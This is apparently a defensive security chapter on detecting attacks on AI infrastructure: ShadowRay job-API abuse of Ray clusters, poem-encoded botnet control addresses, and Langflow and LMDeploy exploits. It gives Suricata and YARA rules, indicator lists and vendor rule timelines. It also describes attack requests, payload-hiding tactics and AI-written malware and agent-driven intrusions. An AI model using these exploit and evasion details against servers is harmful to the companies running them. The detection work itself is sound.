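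Valente and colleagues tested Aray on 416 rule files from a public repository. Aray needed the language model for 234 of the selected rules and worked without it for the other 182. It produced files for 406, and YARA matched each one with its original rule. Of the ten failures, seven depend on a YARA module that Aray does not support, two require the whole file to have a particular hash, which would mean finding a file that produces it, and one compares a number with a value too large for its field. Before the final run, the researchers fixed two failures they had found in the same collection, so the 97.6% success rate may be a little high for rules that Aray has not been tested on.

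These files are useful for testing the whole path from upload to alert. A company could put one in a test folder of its model registry and check that the scanner starts, the rule fires, the file goes into quarantine and somebody receives the alert.

However, a match with a test file doesn't show that a rule is good. `contentis_base64` would pass with a file containing the word "architecture". For the pickle rule developed earlier, a suitable test file could consist of a ZIP signature, the text `/data.pkl` and an import of `posix.system`, with padding between them. PyTorch couldn't load this file because it isn't a working archive, so nothing would run. A match would confirm that YARA interprets the condition as intended, but not that PyTorch puts `data.pkl` in the first kilobyte of its archives. Confirming that requires testing the rule on a file saved by PyTorch, and testing it again whenever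 PyTorch changes its format.

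## ShadowRay: attacks through Ray's own job interface

Ray is an open-source framework for running Python programs on many machines at once. A company that trains or serves large models can install it on a cluster, and Ray then splits the work into tasks, sends them to machines with free processors and collects the results. People often start a program by sending Ray a job. The request goes over HTTP to Ray's Jobs API, which by default shares port 8265 with the web dashboard, and looks like this:

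```
POST /api/jobs/ HTTP/1.1
Host: ray.example.internal:8265
Content-Type: application/json

{"entrypoint": "python train.py", "runtime_env": {"pip": ["torch"]}}
```

The `entrypoint` is a shell command that Ray runs on the cluster, and `runtime_env` lists the packages and settings the job needs. By default Ray doesn't authenticate requests, so anyone who can reach the port can run any command. An attacker doesn't need a poisoned model file or a malformed request, and a malicious job has the same form as one a data scientist would submit.

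### A disputed vulnerability

This behaviour is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers at Anyscale don't accept that it is a flaw. They argue that Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so operators should keep the cluster on a closed network and enforce access controls outside the cluster. The argument has some merit, since anyone with permission to submit jobs could run any command even if Ray had a login page.

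Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, a report for the security company Oligo, object that many users ignore this advice and leave the port open to the internet. They also point out that, because of the dispute, Anyscale never released a fix for CVE-2023-48022, so vulnerability scanners have no safe version number to check for. According to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), an advisory about a later Ray flaw, version 2.52.0 added a token login that is off by default. A company that upgrades without turning it on therefore still accepts anonymous jobs.

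Oligo reported the first attacks in March 2024, named them ShadowRay, and called them the first known campaign against AI workloads. Attackers had been sending jobs to exposed clusters since late 2023. They installed cryptocurrency miners, stole passwords and keys, and copied data from running AI workloads.

In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz reported a second campaign, by different attackers using the name IronErn440. They also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, a figure that includes some honeypots and does not measure how many servers were compromised. The growth since 2024 is unclear because the report gives the earlier number as "a few thousand", while one of its captions describes a tenfold increase, which would put the earlier number above 20,000.

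### What each stage of ShadowRay 2.0 left behind

The attackers first tested which exposed servers would run their commands by sending jobs whose entrypoint was `curl` followed by a long random subdomain of oast[.]fun. This domain belongs to Interactsh, a free tool that security testers use to detect flaws that produce no visible response. If Ray ran the job, the server contacted that subdomain, and the attackers could see the address the request came from.

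A rule can detect the lookup of the name:

```
alert dns $HOME_NET any -> any any (msg:"Lookup of Interactsh callback domain"; dns.query; content:".oast.fun"; nocase; endswith; sid:1000002; rev:1;)
```

An alert from a Ray machine is strong evidence that the command ran, whereas the same name in an incoming request shows only that someone tried. Oligo published one full callback name, but matching the parent domain also catches later ones. The rule will also fire whenever a company's own security testers use Interactsh. It will miss some callbacks, because Interactsh has other public domains, such as oast.pro and oast.live, and anyone can run a private copy.

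Once a server answered, the attackers sent it real jobs. Some only ran `uname -a` or `id` to learn about the machine, while others contained long Bash or Python programs. Ray keeps a history of jobs and their error messages, and the attackers read the errors to fix payloads that had failed. Defenders can search the same history for commands that nobody on the team recognises.

The attackers spread across the cluster using Ray's `NodeAffinitySchedulingStrategy`, which assigns a task to a particular machine. Their script listed every live machine and ran a download command on each. Ray distributes these tasks over its own internal connections, so a sensor that inspects HTTP requests to the dashboard would detect the first job but not the tasks it sent to other machines.

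The download command fetched a script from GitLab. The attackers also scheduled a task on the infected machines. Every 15 minutes, it downloaded the latest `mon.sh` script from their GitLab project, `ironern440-project`, and piped it into Bash, so they could update every infected machine by changing one file. Each download looks like an ordinary encrypted connection to GitLab in network traffic, but the task is easy to find on the host because a training job has very little reason to edit the system's schedule.

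The miners had harmless-looking names. One was `dns-filter`, in the folder `/usr/lib/dev/systemdev/`, and another was `.python3.6`, whose leading dot hides it from ordinary file listings. The attackers also renamed processes to `kworker/0:0`. Linux uses that name for one of its kernel workers, so a rule that matches only the name would alert on almost every Linux machine. A real kernel worker has no program file, and its parent is another kernel process. A rule for a `kworker` process that has a program file would catch the disguise with few false alarms.

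The usual miner was XMRig, a legitimate program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero. It connected to pool.supportxmr[.]com, a pool that combines the work of many miners and pays each a share. The connection used TLS on port 443, which makes the traffic look much like web browsing. The domain name is still visible in the DNS lookup, and may be visible in the SNI if the miner sends one, so the Interactsh rule needs only a new domain and message to cover it. Few users of a company's GPU cluster will have a reason to use the pool.

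Processor load is a less useful signal. The attackers' script counted the cluster's processors and requested 60% of them, and on one large cluster Oligo found 60% of the machines running at full load. The cluster's average load looked normal, and so did the full load on each busy machine, because training also uses all available processing power.

GPU usage was a better clue. On one cluster, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed 0% utilisation. An idle model left loaded would look the same, so this alone doesn't prove mining. Comparing Ray's figure with the GPU driver's should distinguish a miner from an idle model, because the driver would show about 0% utilisation for an idle model but show the GPU as busy if a miner were working.

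Besides miners, Oligo found reverse shells, one of which had been open for 22 hours, and database passwords that the attackers had taken from job settings. One server gave access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. An alert for a miner on a Ray cluster therefore calls for checking whether data was stolen and changing the passwords for everything the cluster could reach, as well as deleting the miner.

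The behavioural rule from the first section, which detects a model server starting a shell, doesn't work for Ray because ordinary Ray jobs also start shells and would constantly trigger it. More informative signs include a Ray job that edits the system's task schedule, adds a key to SSH's `authorized_keys` file or blocks addresses in `/etc/hosts`. The IronErn440 attackers did all three, blocking addresses to cut rival miners off from their pools.

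### A Suricata rule for job submissions

The first version of the rule matches any job:

```
alert http any any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"Ray job submission"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/api/jobs/"; http.request_body; content:"|22|entrypoint|22|"; sid:1000003; rev:1;)
```

`|22|` is the hexadecimal code for a quotation mark. The rule requires the `entrypoint` field name because a request to stop a job also POSTs to an address under `/api/jobs/` but lacks that field. The destination port is `any` because administrators can move the dashboard from port 8265. Ray also accepts jobs at `/api/job_agent/jobs/`, which needs a second rule.

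This version matches both the attackers' callback test and the harmless `python train.py` request at the start of this section. A team that submits 200 jobs a day will get 200 alerts. The rule is useless as an alarm, but it makes a good log because it keeps a record of who submitted each job even if an attacker later deletes Ray's own history.

The second version adds a condition on the source address. An administrator defines a variable, here `$RAY_SUBMITTERS`, with the addresses that may submit jobs, and changes the start of the rule:

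```
alert http !$RAY_SUBMITTERS any -> $HOME_NET any (... same options ...; sid:1000004; rev:1;)
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule now alerts only on jobs from machines that aren't listed. This policy rule works whatever the command is and however the attacker has encoded it, but it raises a false alarm when a colleague submits a job from a new laptop. It also misses an attacker who has taken over a listed machine.

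The third version keeps the source condition and adds a search for download commands after the field name:

```
pcre:"/\b(curl|wget)\b/";
```

The new colleague's `python train.py` no longer triggers an alert, but the rule now misses payloads that hide the command, including the many ShadowRay 2.0 payloads encoded in base64. A narrower pattern would miss more. For example, matching a download piped into a shell works for the malicious pickles in the Rapid7 case but would miss the command that IronErn440 ran on each machine, because that command pipes the script through a text filter and saves it before running it.

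| Job | Any submission | Unlisted source | Unlisted source and download |
|---|---|---|---|
| `python train.py` from the usual scheduler | False alarm | No match | No match |
| `python train.py` from a colleague's new laptop | False alarm | False alarm | No match |
| `wget` for a dataset, then training, from the scheduler | False alarm | No match | No match |
| Callback test from the internet | Match | Match | Match |
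| Base64 payload from the internet | Match | Match | Missed |
| Download command from a hijacked scheduler | Match | Missed | Missed |

The second version is the best choice for most production clusters, where jobs come from a few machines. An administrator can also allow only those addresses through a firewall, as Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend, and then use the rule to check that the firewall is working. They also suggest a proxy that makes people log in before they can reach Ray. `$RAY_SUBMITTERS` then contains only the proxy's address, and a request from any other address has bypassed the login.

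A university cluster with hundreds of users on changing addresses might need the third version. Such a cluster could also apply the download pattern to all sources, which would catch the hijacked scheduler in the last row but raise a false alarm on the dataset download in the third row.

### CVE-2025-62593 and the browser check

Even if Ray is not exposed to the internet, a malicious web page can try to send it a job through the browser of someone inside the network. To prevent this, Ray's developers made it reject job submissions whose User-Agent begins with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. A comment in Ray's code called this check "very weak". According to OSV's advisory, a page can bypass the check in Firefox and Safari because they let it change the User-Agent.

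The attack also needs DNS rebinding. A browser normally restricts a page's access to sites other than its own. The attacker gets around this by serving the page from a domain they control and then pointing that domain at an address inside the visitor's network. The browser still treats it as the same site, so the page can send a job to Ray. The vulnerability is CVE-2025-62593, which GitHub scored at 9.4 out of 10, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail*. Ray 2.52.0 fixes it.

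None of the three rule versions is reliable here. The request comes from a developer's computer, which may well be on the list of permitted sources. If Ray runs on that computer, the request never crosses the network. The public demonstration opens a calculator and uses neither `curl` nor `wget`, so the download pattern misses it.

The Host header is a better place to look. The browser still believes it is talking to the attacker's site, so it puts the attacker's domain in that header. Adding this to the first version limits it to requests that use an unexpected name:

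```
http.host; content:!"ray.example.internal";
```

Colleagues who reach Ray by its IP address would set this off until an administrator added an exception. If Ray runs on the developer's own machine, the company can search its DNS logs for an outside domain that resolves to a local address.

On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it. Taiwan's computer emergency response team, TWCERT/CC, also lists the flaw in its weekly summary of the catalogue, *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*. A catalogue listing confirms that attackers have used a flaw but includes no indicators for defenders to search for.

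Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* analyses honeypot traffic that the security company Bitsight collected from RondoDox, a botnet that tries many different exploits. The botnet first tried CVE-2025-62593 on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was published and almost nine months before CISA listed it. Demonstration code was already public by then.

RondoDox's version could not have worked, because it sent the User-Agent "Mozilla/5.0 (rondo2012@atomicmail[.]io)" and Ray rejects requests whose User-Agent begins with "Mozilla". A signature for that email address is still worth having, because the same sender may try other exploits that do work.

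The botnet also did not need the browser flaw. Someone who can reach Ray directly can send a job with any other User-Agent, which is the original ShadowRay attack. The two attacks look nearly identical from the server, so some of the activity defenders record under CVE-2025-62593 may be exploitation of CVE-2023-48022. Upgrading Ray to 2.52.0 stops the browser attack but not the direct one, unless the administrator also turns on token login.

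### How long the indicators lasted

The takedowns during ShadowRay 2.0 show how long some of its indicators were useful. GitLab removed the attackers' project on 5 November 2025, after Oligo reported it. A replacement appeared on GitHub on 10 November. GitHub blocked the account hosting it on 17 November, and the attackers had a new one running within two hours.

The table adds three addresses that hosted RondoDox's files, with the dates on which Godinho first and last saw them.

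| Indicator | First seen | Last seen or removed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab project `ironern440-project` | By 2 November 2025 | 5 November 2025 | At least 3 days |
| GitHub account `thisisforwork440-ops` | 10 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 7 days |
| 83.252.42[.]112 (RondoDox) | 29 July 2025 | 2 August 2025 | 4 days |
| 38.59.219[.]27 (RondoDox) | 14 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | 11 days |
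| 74.194.191[.]52 (RondoDox) | 7 August 2025 | 29 November 2025 | 114 days |

The GitLab project may have been in use for much longer, since Oligo found signs that the campaign began in September 2024. But Oligo published its indicators on 18 November, after both accounts were gone, and the list did not include the replacement. A company that blocked the listed repository addresses at its firewall that day would not have stopped any new downloads from the live campaign.

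The dead addresses were still useful for finding old infections. A machine with the scheduled task keeps requesting `mon.sh` from GitLab every 15 minutes, even after the file is gone. Searching each machine's schedule for `ironern440` would find the task.

These are some of the indicators from Oligo's list:

```
Reverse shells     18.228.3[.]224 (ports 3876, 48331)
                   18.230.118[.]147 (ports 443, 40331)
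Malware downloads  45.95.168[.]100:8000    185.215.180[.]70:8000
                   162.248.53[.]119:8000   67.217.57[.]240:666
                   45.61.150[.]83:80
Mining pools       pool.supportxmr[.]com:443
                   gulf.moneroocean[.]stream:20128
                   eu.zano.k1pool[.]com:8866
Files              /usr/lib/dev/systemdev/dns-filter   /tmp/dns
                   /etc/init.d/dns-filter   /var/tmp/.ddns.sh
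SHA-256, xd.sh     1f6c69403678646a60925dcffe8509d22bb570c611324b93bec9aea72024ef6b
SHA-256, XMRig     6f445252494a0908ab51d526e09134cebc33a199384771acd58c4a87f1ffc063
```

Sorted by how long each kind is likely to last, they look like this:

| Indicator | Likely life | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repository addresses | Days | The attackers replaced one within two hours |
| IP addresses | Days to months | Three of the 13 on Oligo's list belong to Amazon, which can reassign them |
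| Full callback name | Days | A new one costs nothing |
| Hash of `xd.sh` | Until the next edit | The attackers revised their scripts within days |
| File paths and disguised names | Weeks or longer | Easy to change, but the scripts and scheduled tasks depend on them |
| Wallet address | Weeks or longer | Payments depend on it, though this group did switch wallets |
| Mining pool domains | Months or longer | Many criminals use the same large pools |
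| Job from an unlisted source | Durable | The attack starts with one |
| `kworker` process with a program file | Durable | Any program that uses this disguise has one |

The XMRig hash doesn't have the usual weakness of hashes. The attackers downloaded version 6.16.4 from XMRig's official page and didn't alter it, so the hash also matches unaltered copies used by other criminals and by people who mine with that version on purpose.

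Some entries on Oligo's list should not trigger alerts, such as `disown`, a standard shell command that keeps a program running after its user logs out, and `run.sh`, a file name that many harmless projects use. These entries are still helpful to an analyst who is already examining an infected machine.

### PoeLLM: a server address hidden in a poem

The IronErn440 attackers lost their download address whenever a host removed an account. A newer botnet, PoeLLM, keeps the address of its control server separate from the malware, so its operator can change servers without touching the infected machines. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, described it in October 2026. Markovic (2026), in *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*, reports that the botnet had infected more than 3,400 servers since April. Most of these servers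 appeared to run AI software such as LiteLLM, a gateway for language models, or Ollama. Hundreds of others ran a PDF converter or a code-hosting program.

The malware downloads a poem called "On the Nature of Connection" from GitHub and takes four words from fixed places in it. A dictionary inside the malware turns each word into a number. In one version the words were "driver", "diode", "decryption" and "string", which gave the IP address 92.119.165[.]74. The operator edits the four words to move to another server.

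The operator had done this 11 times by October, according to *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* in Tom's Hardware. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) puts the count at a dozen or more. The first poem dates from 13 April and Lumen's report from 7 October. If each of the 11 edits introduced a new server, the operator used 12 addresses in 177 days, or about 15 days each on average. A company that updated its list of these addresses once a month would usually have an outdated list.

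Many of the addresses never appeared on such lists. Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs told Kapko that crowd-sourced security tools had never flagged many of the servers. The poem contains no link or encrypted text, so nobody without a copy of the malware would have reason to suspect it.

An analyst who has a copy, though, can use the poem to track the operator. Because the dictionary is fixed, a program can check the poem every few minutes and decode each new address the operator publishes. Infected servers also have to contact a mining service. Tom's Hardware quotes Lumen's finding that contact with one such service, Kryptex, was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common. As with ShadowRay 2.0, the mining traffic outlasted the control addresses.

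Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis that the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for a personal blog, describes another Linux backdoor that reads poems. Each of a poem's four lines gives one number. The line's opening phrase, from a list of 16, sets the first four bits of the number, and its ending sets the last four. "The harbor" is at position 12, counting from zero, so a first line that starts with it gives a number from 192 to 207.

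Older builds of this backdoor read their poems from three GitHub accounts that have since disappeared. Builds from mid-October onwards use Pastebin, a site for sharing text, where three poems were still online on 1 December. A rule for the GitHub addresses would have missed these newer builds. The program contains the word lists, so anyone who has them can decode a poem by hand wherever the operator posts it.

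The backdoor hides the addresses of these pages with single-byte XOR. A YARA search for "pastebin.com" with the `xor` modifier should find the newer builds. The search needs to exclude the unencoded text, because many ordinary programs contain the site's name.

### Payloads written by AI

Lumelsky and Elbaz think a language model wrote much of the ShadowRay 2.0 code. The scripts had detailed documentation, pointless status messages and comments that read like answers to a request, such as "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well". This is an inference from style, and some human programmers also over-document their code. The speed of the campaign's recovery is even weaker evidence, because copying a repository to a new account takes minutes with or without AI.

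Whoever wrote them, such comments make tempting signatures because they are long and unusual. They also don't last. Oligo saw the attackers remove all the comments from a script in a single edit, and the program worked just as well without them. The names of Ray's functions are harder to remove, because the script has to call them. This YARA rule uses both:

```
rule Ray_Cluster_Takeover_Script
{
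    strings:
        $comment = "Suppress the warnings inside payload as well"
        $nodes   = "ray.nodes()"
        $pin     = "NodeAffinitySchedulingStrategy"
        $get     = /\b(curl|wget)\b/
        $size64  = "ray.cluster_resources()" base64
    condition:
        filesize < 1MB and
        ($comment or $size64 or ($nodes and $pin and $get))
}
```

`$comment` matches only early copies. The group of three strings matches the script that spread the malware from machine to machine, and would still match if a language model rewrote everything except those calls. It would also match an administrator's script that downloads a model to every machine, so a large Ray team can expect some false alarms. `$size64` matches the base64 form of the call the attackers used to count processors. Few legitimate scripts would encode that call, so this is the most useful of the five strings if attackers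 keep encoding their payloads this way.

Attackers can easily use a language model to write a fresh version of a script for every victim. This most weakens signatures that match hashes or exact text, and has little effect on rules that check the source of a job or changes to a machine's scheduled tasks. Darktrace has described another case of AI-generated malware, which ran in a container called `python-metrics-collector` and fetched its script from a GitHub account that GitHub later banned. IronErn440 also used plausible names and third-party hosting.

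By late 2026, attackers were also using AI agents to carry out whole intrusions. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign against cloud accounts in which nearly every request came from a different IP address, and the attackers used more than 220 addresses against a single target. They rented these addresses from proxy services that route traffic through home internet connections. McCarthy and Ramati conclude that blocking addresses and sharing lists of them does very little against this tactic.

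The same agents put `pentest-recon` in their User-Agent and gave the resources they created names beginning with `pentest-`, often followed by a task number. Operators could easily change these labels, just as RondoDox's operators could stop putting "rondo" in their script names, but many evidently don't bother. Legitimate penetration testers use similar names, so whoever gets the alert should first check whether the company has hired any.

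## Langflow, LMDeploy and MLflow: network rules for one vulnerable request

Ray is designed to run whatever job it receives, so a useful rule for it depends mostly on who sent the request. Other attacks exploit a flaw that only one kind of request can trigger, so a rule can look for that request. Langflow, a visual editor for building AI agents and workflows, had such a flaw before version 1.3.0.

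Langflow's users can write their own components in Python. The editor sends the code to the server for checking:

```
POST /api/v1/validate/code HTTP/1.1
Host: langflow.example.internal:7860
Content-Type: application/json

{"code": "def add(a, b):\n    return a + b"}
```

Indusface's *CVE-2025-3248* explains that the check was meant only to validate the code's structure, but the server executed the code while checking it. The server also didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run Python on it.

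The example above is harmless even on a vulnerable server, because Python doesn't run the body of a function until something calls it. But Python runs some parts of a definition immediately, including the default values of arguments and any decorator, which is a line above the function that starts with `@` and changes how the function behaves. Horizon3.ai, the security company that found the flaw, used a decorator. Security Affairs' *U.S. CISA adds Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* quotes the company's advice to "just stick the payload into a decorator".

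### Matching the flaw instead of the exploit

A rule that searches for the reverse shell code in Horizon3.ai's published example would be the quickest to write and would catch people who copied the example unchanged, but it could miss other attacks. EIP's *CVE-2025-3248*, an entry on a site that tracks exploits, counts 29 public exploits for this flaw, and each can carry a different payload.

All of them still have to meet the conditions that the flaw sets. They must send a POST request to this path, and the code must contain something that Python runs while it defines a function. This rule checks for both:

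```
alert http any any -> $HOME_NET any (msg:"Langflow code check with a call inside a definition"; flow:established,to_server; http.method; content:"POST"; http.uri; content:"/api/v1/validate/code"; http.request_body; content:"def"; pcre:"/@\s*[\w.]+\s*\(|def\s+\w+\s*\([^)]*=\s*[\w.]+\s*\(/"; sid:1000005; rev:1;)
```

The first half of the regular expression matches a decorator that calls a function, and the second half matches a default value that calls one. The table compares this rule with one that matches the exploit's text and one that matches only the request's method and path.

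| Request | Text of one exploit | Method and path | Path and call in a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon3.ai's example | Match | Match | Match |
| Another payload in a decorator | Missed | Match | Match |
| Payload in a part of the definition that the pattern doesn't cover | Missed | Match | Missed |
| Colleague checks the `add` function | No match | False alarm | No match |
| Colleague's function has the decorator `@retry(times=3)` | No match | False alarm | False alarm |
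| Colleague's function has the comment "ask ana@example.com (finance)" | No match | False alarm | False alarm |

The third rule is good for deciding which alerts to read first, but it can miss attacks. Python also evaluates other expressions during a definition, and JSON allows several ways to write the same character, which Suricata does not decode before comparing. It makes sense to keep the method-and-path rule running as well, as a log.

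If only a few people should edit workflows, a list of permitted source addresses works as well here as it does for Ray. Recorded Future's *Langflow* recommends blocking public access to the path when a company can't upgrade. An alert from any of these rules shows only an attempt. A server on version 1.3.0 or later should refuse the request, so the analyst first checks which version was running.

The rules above that check the old path miss a later Langflow vulnerability, CVE-2026-33017. It is in `/api/v1/build_public_tmp/{flow_id}/flow`, which lets visitors run a workflow that its owner has made public. According to Wazuh, the request can include an optional `data` field that replaces the owner's workflow with the visitor's, and Langflow then passes any Python in it to `exec`. A new rule would need to check for the new path and the `data` field. A rule that matches the text of the first exploit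 might catch this attack if the attacker reused the same payload, and a behavioural rule that detects Langflow starting a shell could catch attacks through either path.

### When the rules arrived

The CVE record was published on 7 April 2025 (GCVE, 2025) and included the vulnerable path, so a defender could have written the method-and-path rule that day, before any vendor rule was available.

| Date | Event | Days since the CVE record |
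|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2025 | CVE record published | 0 |
| 9 April 2025 | Disclosure date in Rapid7's *Langflow AI RCE* | 2 |
| 5 May 2025 | CISA lists the flaw as exploited | 28 |
| 14 May 2025 | Juniper signature | 37 |
| 15 May 2025 (probably) | Snort rule 64895 | 38 |
| 20 November 2025 | Revision of Snort rule 64895 | 227 |
| 20 August 2026 | Trend Micro rule 1012619 | 500 |

The date of the first attack is unclear, but attacks had begun by 5 May, when CISA listed the flaw as exploited. The first two network rules in the table came more than a week later. Recorded Future published addresses from which the monitoring company GreyNoise had detected exploit attempts.

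The Snort date is an inference from the rule's number. Cisco's research group Talos, which writes most Snort rules, numbers new ones in sequence. The new rules in Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-05-13* (2025) go up to 64883, and those in Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-05-22* (2025) start at 64921. Rule 64895 falls between them. Cisco Talos' *Snort Subscriber Rules Update 2025-05-15* (2025) announces a release between those two dates, with changes to the web server rule group that includes 64895. Paying subscribers get Talos rules immediately and registered users get them free after 30 days, so a free user would have waited until mid-June.

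Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-11-20* (2025) lists the rule as modified but doesn't describe the change. In Trend Micro's *Rule Update 26-045* (2026), an asterisk marks a new version of an existing rule. Rule 1012619 has no asterisk, so it was new in that update, which came more than 15 months after CISA's listing. Before then, a general rule against code injection might have protected Trend Micro's customers from some of the attacks.

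A vendor can also have several rules for one flaw because it sells several products. FortiGuard Labs' *Langflow.validate_code.Remote.Code.Execution* and *090502360* describe the same Langflow attack for two Fortinet products, and Fortinet has a third rule for its network monitoring service. A customer with only one of these products has only that product's rule.

### Why some rules ship switched off

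Each line in Talos's published lists of rule changes gives a rule's number, default state and alert message. In the November 2025 list, the Langflow rule is number 1:64895 and is ENABLED by default.

Most of the new Snort 2 rules are disabled by default. Talos added 64 rules in the two May lists, the November list and Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-12-04* (2025), and 51 of them had the state DISABLED. An administrator who installs the updates and changes nothing runs only the other 13. The Snort 3 lists omit the state because in Snort 3 the administrator's chosen policy determines which rules run.

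One reason to disable a rule is that most companies don't run the program it protects. On their networks the rule uses processing time and can only raise alerts about attacks that would fail.

False alarms are another reason. Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2025-10-21* (2025) includes a disabled rule for CrushFTP, a file transfer server. The rule looks for a large number of requests to one address, and its documentation, Cisco Talos' *SERVER-WEBAPP CrushFTP AS2 validation potential remote code execution attempt*, lists known false positives. A busy but legitimate client could plausibly trigger it. By contrast, Cisco Talos' *SERVER-WEBAPP spider-flow saveFunction Java expression language injection attempt* describes a rule that examines one parameter, `script`, in requests to `/function/save`, and lists no known false positives. The Langflow rule above is closer to the spider-flow rule.

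Juniper is similarly cautious about its Langflow signature. Juniper Networks' *HTTP* (2025) rates the attack as critical and suggests dropping the connection, but sets the "Recommended" field to "False". Customers who load only the recommended signatures will probably not have it.

On 7 August 2026, Emerging Threats released 11 free rules and four for paying customers only. None of the 15 was for AI software. The same release disabled a rule for detecting path traversal in POST requests to any web application. Emerging Threats doesn't explain why, but a pattern that broad is likely to match a lot of harmless traffic.

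This problem is harder for web application firewalls. They sit in front of a website and usually decrypt HTTPS, so they can read request bodies that a network sensor can't. They also normally block the requests they match, so a false alarm turns away a customer. Cloudflare's *Changelog* shows that the company usually starts a new rule in log-only mode, which records matches without blocking them, and later changes it to "Block" or "Disabled". In urgent cases, such as a serious Microsoft SharePoint flaw in 2025, Cloudflare blocks matches from the start.

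In one weekly update from around August 2025, Cloudflare moved seven rules to "Block" and four to "Disabled". Three of the disabled rules were for BentoML, a framework for serving models. They targeted a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. BentoML downloads files from addresses that users supply, so an attack and a normal request have the same form. This may be why Cloudflare disabled the rules, although it gave no reason in the changelog.

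Microsoft also lets customers disable individual rules in its managed firewall or choose an action for each. It warns them to carry these choices over when they change to a new version of the rule set. A company that forgets could lose a rule it had turned on.

### Which AI software has rules

The table lists published rules for software that builds, serves or tracks models. The last column gives each rule's state in the release notes. Administrators can change this state.

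| Software | What the rule covers | Rule | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Code validation (CVE-2025-3248) | Snort 64895 | Enabled by November 2025 |
| Langflow | Code validation (CVE-2025-3248) | Juniper signature | Not recommended |
| Langflow | Code validation (CVE-2025-3248) | Trend Micro 1012619 | Not stated |
| Langflow | Cross-origin requests to the token refresh endpoint | Snort 66516 | Not stated in the Snort 3 list |
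| LangChain-Chatchat | Path traversal in file uploads | Snort 65546 and 65552 | Disabled |
| Flowise | Path traversal; possible authentication bypass | Snort 65549 and 65550 | Disabled |
| MLflow | Path traversal in `artifact_location` | Snort rule described earlier | Not stated |
| LiteLLM | SSRF (CVE-2024-6587) | Cloudflare 100804 | Disabled after logging |
| BentoML | SSRF (CVE-2025-54381) | Cloudflare 100841, 100841A and 100841B | Disabled after logging |
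| Open WebUI | SSRF (CVE-2024-7959) | Cloudflare 100835 | Block |
| Ms-Swift | Code execution through YAML files (CVE-2025-50460) | Cloudflare 100576 | Block |
| Ollama | Outside connections; excessive requests | Elastic host rule; Splunk log search | Depends on the site |
| Ray, Triton, vLLM | – | None in the lists below | – |

Rule 66516 comes from Cisco Talos' *Talos Rules 2026-05-28* (2026).

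Ray, Triton and vLLM don't appear in the four Talos lists from 2025 counted above, or in the August 2026 updates from Emerging Threats and Trend Micro. Each list covers only a few days of changes, so older or later rules may well exist. Still, most published network rules are for programs with a web interface, where an attack tends to be one recognisable HTTP request. Rules for model servers are scarcer, and some of those servers' worst flaws are in the traffic between worker processes.

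Searching for a product's name can miss its rule. Talos's list misspells Flowise as "Flowwise" in the message for rule 65549, and Cloudflare lists LiteLLM under the name of its developer, BerriAI. Searching for the CVE number finds the Cloudflare entry but not the Talos ones, because the messages in Talos's lists don't include CVE numbers.

### LMDeploy: eight minutes with an image loader

LMDeploy is a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. It can serve models that accept images, and a user can send the address of an image instead of the image itself:

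```
{"type": "image_url", "image_url": {"url": "https://example.com/cat.png"}}
```

The server then fetches the address. Until version 0.12.3, LMDeploy did not check whether that address was inside its own network. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the maintainers' warning that attackers could use this to reach internal networks and cloud metadata services. A cloud machine contacts its metadata service, usually at 169.254.169.254, to get information about itself, which can include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account.

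Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack on its LMDeploy honeypot came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. That figure depends on which publication starts the clock:

| Publication | Time (UTC) | Time until the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | 18 April 2026, 15:09 | 3 days 12 hours |
| CVE entry in the US vulnerability database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
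| Advisory on GitHub's main advisory page | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig uses the last one because few people monitor individual repositories for advisories. It also set up its honeypot only after the advisory appeared, so it could not have recorded an earlier attack. The true gap could be shorter or, counting from the first publication, several times longer. Either way, it is much shorter than the 38 days Snort's Langflow rule took.

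No public exploit existed at the time. Sysdig argues that a language model can now write one from a detailed advisory. That's plausible, but nothing in the attack shows that it happened here. The exploit is an ordinary request with a different address, and a person who had read the advisory could have written it in minutes.

The attacker sent ten requests from 103.116.72[.]119 in eight and a half minutes. The first asked LMDeploy to fetch credentials from the metadata service. Others tried the server's own Redis and MySQL database ports and two web ports. Another used a subdomain of requestrepo[.]com, a callback service like the Interactsh domains in the ShadowRay attacks. The attacker also read the server's list of functions and sent an empty request to `/distserve/p2p_drop_connect`, which can disconnect one part of an LMDeploy cluster from another.

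Sysdig doesn't show that a real victim would have lost credentials this way. LMDeploy expects an image, so a page of text might have produced only an error. But even an error can reveal whether a port is open, so the attacker could still have mapped the internal network.

### A rule for internal addresses

A first attempt might search every request body for internal addresses. On a chat server this would constantly raise false alarms, because programmers ask language models about `http://localhost:8080` all day. This version looks only at the address field:

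```
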